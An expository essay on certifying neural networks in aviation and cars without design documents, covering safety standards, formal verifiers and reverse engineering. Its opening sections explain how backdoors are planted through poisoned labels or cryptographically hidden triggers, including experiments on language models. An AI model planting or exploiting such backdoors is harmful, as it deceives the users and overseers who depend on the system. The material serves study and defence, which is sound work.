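A backdoor is an unintended function that an attacker builds into software and can switch on with a chosen trigger. To plant one in a pedestrian detector, an attacker might add a few hundred photographs of people wearing a certain yellow badge to the training data, without the boxes that mark them as pedestrians. The detector then scores as usual on the test set but misses anyone who wears the badge. A reviewer can't find the backdoor by looking for parts that don't trace to a requirement, because none of the network's weights do.

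Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical inspection. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any application approved, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether the network contains such a backdoor.

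One of their constructions works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a calculation that approves the loan if certain digits in the application form a valid signature for the rest. The bank can submit as many applications as it likes, but to find one that triggers the backdoor it would have to forge a signature. This protects the backdoor only against testing from outside. Someone who studied the network's internals might recognise the signature check.

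A second construction stays hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and learns how to combine the results. The company uses the agreed method and data, but it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make a small change to an input and reverse the network's answer. To distinguish these numbers from ordinary random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer of random neurons between input and output.

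These proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the attacker controls the random numbers and that the mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company had used them correctly. The results with full access cover only these two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

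A conventional design document would not solve this problem by itself. It could specify exactly how to draw the random numbers, but no efficient test of the finished numbers would reveal that the company had drawn them differently. The bank would need to control the training process as well as inspect the result.

Many backdoors in research on language models, like the one in the badge example, enter through the labels in poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these backdoors can't have the same kind of protection. The attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the network to recognise the trigger. A defender who has the weights, the training method and as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker to teach the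 network.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the key was random enough to make the rule hard to learn.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. A developer who has never seen the yellow badge cause a failure has no such examples and may not suspect a backdoor. As Kaneko notes, detecting a backdoor is a different problem from reconstructing its rule. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who alter the weights directly or control the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

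### How good is the evidence for design documents?

All this assumes that the traditional checks are useful. Sceptics can fairly question this, since design documents are expensive and nobody has measured how many accidents they prevent.

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Developers were then using DO-178B, the previous version of the aircraft software standard. He thought the standard seemed to work well, but that nobody knew exactly how well or why. He wrote that the good record might also be due to the companies' experience and caution, the slow pace of change in aircraft design, and the lessons investigators learned from every accident. The record has since worsened. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

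He also tried to separate the standard's contribution from that of testing. The probability that a program fails is at most

P(the program is imperfect) × P(it fails, if it is imperfect).

A program is "imperfect" here if it could ever cause a safety failure. Based on several incidents, Rushby suspected that recent flight software failed dangerously about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He thought that extensive testing of whole systems and aircraft might show that even an imperfect program would fail less than once in a thousand. If so, the standard may be reducing the probability of imperfection only to about one in 10,000, with testing providing the rest. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the documents and reviews may contribute much less to safety than the safety record implies.

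According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. Supporters of design documents can take this as evidence that the documents have nearly eliminated the errors they are meant to catch. Critics can answer that the industry spends heavily on checks low in the V while the dangerous mistakes happen near the top. Both may be right. The failure reports aren't enough to tell how much the documents help, because they don't show how many coding errors there would have been without them.

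Graydon and Holloway also write, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, that there is "little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy of these standards". Developers who follow standards may build safe software because they are careful, not because of the standards. Several participants at their workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, and called the lack of record-keeping a missed opportunity.

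Weak evidence about a whole standard doesn't make every check within it doubtful. Whatever the accident statistics show, three hundred tests are fewer than a million, and a forgotten workshop mode revealed by a coverage report is a real problem. It is not known how often such problems would have hurt anyone.

The uncertainty is also a reason to be careful about removing checks. Rushby warns that a replacement for MC/DC might test the code thoroughly but unintentionally weaken the standard by failing to enforce detailed requirements or expose unreachable code.

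Developers of neural networks can't rely on aviation's safety record, because it comes from software that had design documents. Writing the missing documents would not be enough to make that record apply to neural networks. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard may work less well for systems with more complex functions or more autonomy than for the systems on which its reputation is based.

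## What do safety standards ask for in their place?

Companies want to put neural networks in aircraft and cars, so regulators have to decide what evidence to accept in place of the missing design documents. Their draft standards mostly keep the requirement at the top of the V and the test of the whole system. For the layers between them, developers must supply evidence about the data, the training and the finished network.

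### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, published the W-shaped process in 2020. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) list its steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. The W is two Vs side by side. In the first, engineers prepare the data, train a network and test it on an ordinary computer. In the second, they convert the network into a program for the aircraft's computer and test it again.

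Suppose the network has to find airport signs in a camera image. The steps and their nearest counterparts in the V-model are:

| Step | What engineers do | What it replaces | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | State which signs the network must find, and in what conditions | Nothing, since these are ordinary high-level requirements | Nothing at this level |
| Data management | Collect and label images that match the requirements | Part of the low-level requirements | A rule for images outside the dataset |
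| Learning process management | Choose measures of success, candidate networks and training tools | Part of the software architecture | A stated job for each part of the network |
| Model training | Train networks and compare them on the validation set | Writing the source code | A reason for each weight |
| Learning process verification | Score the chosen network on the test set and study its mistakes | Review of the low-level requirements against the high-level ones | Tests of the parts |
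| Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | Compiling the code | Very little |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy on that computer | Tests of the program against its low-level requirements | A correct output for each part |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the data fit the requirements and that the team used them properly | Review of the trace links | Links from weights to requirements |
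| Requirements verification | Test the whole system | Nothing, since this is an ordinary system test | Nothing at this level |

Engineers can check the conversion almost as strictly as they check conventional code, by giving the same image to the trained network and the aircraft's version and comparing the outputs. But if the trained network misses signs in fog, a perfectly converted version will miss them too.

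The test in the middle of the W has to catch that kind of mistake, but it is a weaker check. In D'Amour and colleagues' work, copies of one network had nearly equal test scores but behaved differently on altered images. Cima and colleagues also warn that trying several networks on the test set must be carefully controlled. If engineers try 100 and keep the best, part of its lead may be luck with those particular images.

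### EASA's substitute for traceability

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements. The agency therefore relies heavily on the operational design domain, which describes the conditions the network should handle, such as particular airports, distances and weather. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, says the concept paper calls this description a "proxy" for traceability.

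A description of the operating domain is a poor substitute for traceability when a reviewer is looking for behavior that no requirement calls for. With traceability, a reviewer could find the lines that muted the overspeed alarm after a radio call, because they matched no requirement. A domain description would not expose them, since radio calls are a normal part of flight. Likewise, a network might ignore any sign with a sticker on it, even in fair weather and at the right distance. The domain limits the situations in which people use the network, but it doesn't describe how the network behaves in them.

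In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues compared EASA's guidance at the time with DO-178C. They found no EASA objective for identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements to higher ones, or measuring how well tests cover low-level requirements or lines of code. The proposed third issue of the guidance asks for "development explainability", a technical account of the AI for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. This comes closer to a design document, but it is meant to explain how the system reaches its results, and nobody has to write it before training.

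The same blog post describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one if an AI system clearly makes operations safer. The proposal would set a minimum level and exclude the most catastrophic failures. It has some appeal, because keeping a useful warning system out of the cockpit can lead to deaths. But if the proposal allowed a move from Level C to Level D, it would also remove the objectives for low-level requirements.

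None of this is binding yet. EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. EASA's outline of the underlying framework covers requirements, data, testing and monitoring in service, but does not describe what a network's parts do. EASA (2026) published the proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. In September, the agency still presented both as proposals, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation.

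### The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards organisation, has worked on a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides on the standard's seventh draft, describes the low-level design that a machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

The committee draws a boundary around one or more networks and the data processing they need, and engineers treat everything inside as a single unit called a "machine learning constituent". Conventional development applies down to this boundary. Inside it, developers follow a process for data and training and show that the networks perform well enough. According to the slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

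The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it above Level C, which might be a sensible limit, judging by the 3/n rule. Aviation authorities usually want failures with "major" effects, which correspond to Level C, to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months with 100 systems running continuously. For catastrophic failures, which correspond to Level A, they need 3 billion hours. Tests that resemble real use can therefore replace much of the missing design evidence at Level C, but not at Level A.

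The committee received about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. It lists ED-324 as a draft, with the next meeting due on 7 December.

### A runway sign reader at Level D

Developers may not need a new standard if the network's function has low enough criticality. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) reviewed each DO-178C objective and concluded that a network can satisfy all those that apply at Level D.

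They treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, because a programmer can write code directly from its arithmetic. Aviation engineers do something similar when they design a controller as an executable model and produce code from it. Aravantinos and Diehl instead treated the dataset, the network architecture and the training settings as the low-level requirements. Unlike a dataset, a network specifies exactly what to compute, but a reader can't tell from it why those computations are needed or whether the result is right.

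This causes no formal difficulty at Level D, because DO-178C has no objectives at that level for developing, reviewing or tracing low-level requirements, or for structural coverage.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried this with a hypothetical device that reads airport signs aloud to the pilot. The pilot can also see the signs, so a failure would have minor effects. The network had to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall, handle at least three in one image, and detect more than 95% correctly. They counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed the images as they would a document.

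The final dataset had 500 images from a flight simulator, with 30% reserved for testing, and about 50 real frames from online videos. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images, but only after repeated corrections. Dmitriev and colleagues studied its failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained, enlarging the dataset from 100 to 500 images until the score was high enough. This is a reasonable way to improve a network, but it makes the final score less reliable evidence of how the network would perform on new images.

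The real images are also too few to support the requirement alone. Even if each showed one sign and the network made no mistakes, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule, above the required maximum of 5%. Dmitriev and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the concept and didn't attempt full testing. Even so, a project can meet every Level D objective on paper with rather weak evidence about the network, since certification practice doesn't prescribe how many of the test images must be real.

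### The objectives that return at Level C

A more ambitious version of the device would warn the crew, or even brake, if the aircraft was about to pass a stop sign without permission. This makes it Level C, and in *Runway Sign Classifier* Dmitriev and colleagues had to deal with the objectives that Level D had spared them:

| Objective | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Develop low-level requirements | Count the trained network as the low-level requirements |
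| Show that these comply with the high-level requirements | Test the network on images |
| Identify derived low-level requirements | Not feasible, so rely on a second network |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Not feasible, so rely on a second network |
| Show that tests cover the low-level requirements | No suitable measure, so rely on a second network |
| Show that tests run every line of code | Uninformative, so rely on a second network |

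The second network has a different architecture. A different person built it in a different programming language and trained it on images from a different flight simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' answers and blocks the output if they disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that with this arrangement, each network needs only Level D assurance for the whole device to reach Level C. Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network before its conversion, and justified 5 by the use of two networks and a monitor.

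Aviation has long used dissimilar components in this way to protect against faults. But the value of using two networks depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each misses 1% of signs and the misses are independent, both miss one sign in 10,000. If half of each network's misses involve signs that are hard for both, such as signs in glare, both miss about one in 200. The monitor can't catch these misses because the networks agree. Without design documents, engineers have to estimate the overlap from tests.

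The monitor divides the area where the two predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.32 and both networks name the same kind of sign. Two boxes of equal size can pass when they share slightly less than half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the device available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from the largest error that would be safe.

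They did manage to trace the data to written requirements. Each image has tags for the airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways position, and a tool links these tags to the requirements. The traceability table covers 552 images, with some for every condition it lists, including 48 with snow. However, the requirements name three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges for each of the other three conditions, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. At least 744 combinations therefore have no image. Some of these hardly matter, such as snow in San Diego, but fog at dusk in Boston might. The links don't show whether the network will handle a combination that has no images.

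### Training examples as specifications

The National Academies accept more openly that low-level requirements are absent. In their scenario-based V-model, the specification of each learned component is its set of training examples. The Academies want engineers to design that set as carefully as they would a written specification.

Engineers first divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. They then divide the system into components and specify how much data each component needs for each scenario and how the data must vary. Scoring each scenario separately can reveal a serious weakness that an average score would hide. If 1% of test images show snow, a network that misses every sign in the snow can still score 99% overall, but it scores zero in the snow scenario. Engineers can also require higher accuracy in scenarios where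 mistakes would do more harm.

To decide how much data to collect, engineers plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose 10,000 images give an error rate of 8%, and each tenfold increase in data halves it. A million images would reduce the rate to 2%, but reaching 0.1% would take about 21 billion. At some point, handling the remaining errors elsewhere, perhaps with another sensor, costs less than collecting more data. Engineers make this design decision in advance, for a reason that a reviewer can check.

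Each component also needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and a separate team must collect its own test data. Testers should look for shortcuts too. One network relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs, which a tester could discover by changing the background.

The National Academies acknowledge that a specification made of examples will always be incomplete, so its users have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between them. No one can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects already identified are representative of future ones. The committee concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. The scenario-based V-model is therefore best read as a plan for gathering better evidence.

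### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which can appear faster than a full standard but carries less weight. It supplements ISO 26262, the existing standard for car software.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive requirements for the AI system, including properties such as robustness, from the vehicle's safety requirements. Datasets have their own life cycle of requirements, design, verification and maintenance, which closely resembles the data side of the W. ISO/PAS 8800 puts more weight than the W does on an assurance argument, a written case that explains why all the evidence together shows that the system is acceptably safe. For example, the developer of a pedestrian detector would have to argue that the night-time images are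 good enough for the roads where the car will drive.

An explicit argument helps a reviewer find a weak step. It doesn't supply the missing knowledge about the network's interior, and a developer can write a persuasive argument even when the dataset is poor.

### Can developers carry out the W?

Critics of the W-shaped process have mostly questioned whether its objectives can be met in practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use, so it remains unclear how to meet many of the objectives. It proposes filling this gap with more documents for the design levels above the network, including a breakdown of the system's functions from which engineers can derive the network's operating conditions.

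EASA paid for a two-year project to find suitable methods. In the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate even a few of these factors. They found that the methods helped organise an assessment but gave "fuzzy" information and depended on careful expert judgment. They also caution against some mathematical estimates of how well a network will perform on new data, because certain estimates improve as actual performance worsens.

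This is a serious problem for the W, because it makes so much of the proof depend on the data. A reviewer can compare the number 340 in a low-level requirement with the number in the code, but has to judge whether 500 images adequately represent the world's airport signs, and two competent reviewers might disagree.

### The Overarching Properties

Some engineers think regulators should stop looking for a replacement for each document. In the late 2010s, a group of regulators, researchers and manufacturers convened by the FAA proposed judging a product by three Overarching Properties. Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely states what people want. Correctness means that the product does what the description states under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable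 effect.

None of these properties is defined in terms of low-level requirements or structural coverage. On this view, design layers are one way to show that a product has the properties, and developers may use another if it works. Holloway and Graydon left low-level requirements out of DO-178C's main safety argument, which is consistent with this view. The proposal is also fairer to new technology than a list of objectives written for human programmers.

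A developer who follows DO-178C knows roughly what evidence an assessor will accept. A developer who instead has to satisfy three abstract properties is freer to choose the evidence, but has to persuade the assessor that an unfamiliar kind is sufficient. Regulators would need the expertise to judge each argument.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In the overspeed alarm, a reviewer can find the lines that mute the warning and ask what harm they could do. In a network, nobody can yet reliably separate the parts that the description calls for from the rest. Engineers can limit the damage by restricting the outputs. Because the sign reader can only report a sign's type and position, engineers can list the ways it might go wrong and protect against them. They can't make such a short list for an AI system that writes and runs its own programs.

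Developers would not have to identify the unneeded parts if the description ruled out every harmful output and they could prove that the network met that description for every possible input.

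## Can a network be proved correct without design documents?

Researchers in formal verification try to produce such proofs. They choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where f is the function the network computes.

Suppose a network imitates the overspeed alarm. X could contain every run of four speed readings in which the last three are above 340 knots, and Y could contain only the output "warn". A proof would have to cover every speed above 340, so it would fail for a network whose limit was 350. The proof would not require anyone to know which weights encoded the limit.

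### How a verifier works

Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks use it as the fixed function in each layer. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the requirement is that y is never negative.

The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The lowest possible y is the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second.

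| Quantity | x from 0 to 1 | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| x − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| y | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |

For the whole range of x, the method gives a lower bound of −0.5 for y, so it can't prove the requirement. But y could reach −0.5 only if x were 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other at the same time. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes this impossible case. The lower bound is then 0 in both halves, which proves that y is never negative.

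A better method tracks how each quantity depends on x. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between the lines x − 0.5 and x/2. Since ReLU(x) is just x in this range, y lies between x − x/2 = x/2 and x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves that y stays between 0 and 0.5 without any splitting.

The best current verifiers combine the two ideas. They enclose each neuron between straight lines and calculate bounds on the output. If the bounds are too wide, the verifiers divide the input range or treat a neuron's positive and zero cases separately, then recalculate the bounds. They also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

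Splitting can take a very long time, because n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. In practice, many neurons are either always positive or always zero throughout the range being checked, so a verifier doesn't have to split them.

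### What verifiers can prove today

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

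The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, so verifiers may improve quickly.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task of the networks | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
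| Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The problems for VGG16, a large image classifier, allow changes to as little as one pixel of a photograph, which leaves most of the network's calculations nearly fixed. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the competition's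 transformers as deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers. These transformers classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the problems are a weak test of whether a verifier can be trusted. The problems' designers had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks and 94 answers from another tool, NeuralSAT. They want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

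### The collision-avoidance networks

The 186 aircraft problems come from the best-known case in the field, ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers had calculated the best advisories from a mathematical model of encounters and stored them in tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tables took up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the size to about 3 MB. Unlike a pedestrian detector, these networks have a formal reference, since anyone can look up the right answer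 in the tables.

Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks, each of which has 300 ReLU neurons. For example, they proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. The early proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

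In each of the 47 refutations, the tools found a specific encounter in which a network violated a property. Engineers can examine that encounter and correct the network, even though they can't trace the mistake to particular weights.

But these properties cover only part of what is in the tables. A network could satisfy both of the examples above and still advise a left turn when the table specifies a right turn. No property of a single advisory guarantees that the aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

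Clavière and colleagues therefore analyse the networks and the aircraft together. They start with every position and heading at which an intruder could come within sensor range, here 8,000 feet. They then calculate a region that contains every position the intruder could reach in the next second, find all the advisories the networks might give there, and repeat for 20 seconds. If no region comes within 500 feet of the aircraft, they have proved that there is no collision. The proof links the top requirement to the networks without any low-level requirements. However, it assumes that both aircraft are at the same altitude and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, so an intruder that turns would need another proof.

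### Safety Nets

A different approach is to compare the networks with the table at every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system, one with horizontal advisories and one with vertical ones. They trained small networks on the tables, tested them on every entry, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The software first looks for the current situation in this list of corrections and uses the network's answer only if the situation isn't listed.

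The table contains every situation the system can look up, so there are no new examples, and the network can be trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. The quality of the network affects only the length of the list, which might be nearly as long as the table if the network is very poor, but the system would still be correct.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
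|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Situations the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of all advisories, at one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row, which is calculated from the number of situations, suggests that these small systems don't need networks. A plain list would give the same advisories in less space. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the systems' sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger table. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. They also say that the real system would have far more situations, over a billion in each part of the horizontal version. It is not yet known whether Safety Nets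 would save memory there.

The correctness result is more convincing, but it applies only to the situations in the table. If an intruder's distance falls between two entries, the software rounds to the nearest one. The original system interpolates, so its advisory could be different. An earlier version of Safety Nets avoided this gap by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, the developers stored the table's answer.

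"Correct" here also means only that the system matches the table. If the table gives dangerous advice in some encounter, the Safety Net will give the same advice. According to Christensen and colleagues, the exhaustive check meets EASA's objectives for verifying a trained network, but engineers would still have to validate the table.

### There is no formula for a pedestrian

For a pedestrian detector, X should contain every possible photograph of a pedestrian, and Y should contain the output "pedestrian". A verifier needs X as a formula about pixel values, but nobody knows how to write one, just as nobody could write the detector's low-level requirements. The National Academies make the same point about cars, and note that developers therefore have to rely on testing.

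Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take one photograph and prove that the network's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. This property is easy to write as a formula, and checking it can expose weaknesses. Two of the three traffic-sign networks in the competition recognise more than 95% of ordinary German signs, yet α,β-CROWN found a small change that altered the label in 36 of the 45 problems.

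Still, robustness is a much weaker property than correctness. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, a robustness proof may show only that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy. The proof covers only that photograph and its near copies. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and the transformer problems allow a change of one step, which is too small to notice. If the pedestrian moves half a metre, some pixels may change by 100 steps, and the proof would not cover the new image.

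Larger changes are harder to withstand, and training a network to withstand them can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make robustness proofs possible. One of them, trained for changes of up to two steps, labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved the label correct and robust for 66% of the images and ran out of time on another 7%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labels only 57% of ordinary images correctly, with proofs for 35%.

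Some of the competition's problems are meant to describe more realistic changes. In one set, a camera moves while a network identifies an object in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

In another set, one network draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This is closer to the real requirement because the first network serves as a definition of "a vehicle at this distance". But that network has no specification either, and if it never draws motorcycles, the proof doesn't cover them.

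### Sentences and honest answers

Language causes the same difficulty. One competition task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts the user's sentence into numbers, and a small network uses 30 of them to classify it. To define X, researchers write variations of a sentence, convert them all, and take the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then checks every point in the box.

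The box may leave out other ways of asking the question. It may also contain points that correspond to a different question or to no sentence at all, so some of the 662 refutations in the table above may be harmless. The proofs cover only the small network, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that the system had recognised the question. To prove that a chatbot answers honestly, developers would have to define the set of honest answers to every question. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe and the chatbot says yes. Whether that answer is honest depends on what information the chatbot has about the bridge, and perhaps on whether it is trying to mislead the engineer. Nobody knows how to express these conditions as a formula about words or weights.

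Faster verifiers might one day handle networks with billions of weights, and an explanation of how a network works internally might shorten the proofs, but developers would still have to say what to prove.

### Which functions can do without design layers?

The best candidates for such a proof are networks that imitate a table or program whose answers engineers already accept. A complete comparison with this reference catches unintended functions as well as ordinary mistakes, because any departure counts as an error. Engineers can also judge the effect of retraining by repeating the comparison, without trace links. The network can do without design layers partly because people have already done design work to produce the reference. For the collision-avoidance tables, they had to write down how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be.

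Some controllers may not need such a reference. If a system has few inputs and its physics is well understood, engineers can write "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" as a formula and try to prove it for the whole system. The result is only as good as the model of the physics. Current examples are small. One set in the competition has control tasks with two to six inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved six of its 12 properties and refuted the other six.

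For other tasks, ordinary code can check each output before anyone uses it. If a network suggests a flight path, a short conventional program can reject any path that crosses closed airspace. Engineers would need design documents for the checking program, but they could enforce that rule without explaining the network. The check would not ensure that the network finds a good path, or any path at all.

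When engineers can state only a few properties, a proof is useful evidence but can't replace the missing design documents. For example, the developers of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts can require that the estimate move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes, and a verifier can prove this near chosen readings. But the network could satisfy that property and still overestimate the life of every part by a year.

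Pedestrian detectors and general-purpose chatbots are the hardest to prove correct, because their developers can't write the main requirement as a formula and have no design documents that would let them check the parts separately.

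## Can missing design documents be written afterwards?

For pedestrian detectors and chatbots, one remaining option is to train the network first and write the missing design documents afterwards. Aviation engineers have long written design documents for ordinary software after the code, a practice they call reverse engineering. Certifiers have accepted the results even for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

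### Why the code sometimes comes first

Engineers often don't fully understand what a demanding real-time system has to do until they have built a prototype. In an announcement by Verocel (2009), a company that verifies safety-critical software, the certification consultant Mike DeWalt explained that a successful prototype often becomes the basis of the product because development is expensive. The developers then have working code but no requirements for it. Other developers buy a library or download a free one, and receive only the code.

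One section of DO-178B, the standard in force at the time, allowed developers to use reverse engineering to regenerate missing documents. But another section stated that low-level requirements are developed from high-level ones. Read literally, this meant that a team that worked backwards from the code could never comply.

In June 2003, an international group of certification authorities called CAST raised concerns about reverse engineering in a position paper, CAST-18. The group worried that developers would leave this work out of their plans, that the new documents would be hardly more abstract than the code, and that the trace links would have gaps. It also worried that nobody who understood the original design would be available to check the result. According to the FAA's web page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, and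 it has been inactive since October 2016.

Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, objected to developers who treated reverse engineering as paperwork. In their view, it has to establish that the documents are correct, that people understand the software, and that the software does what the system requires.

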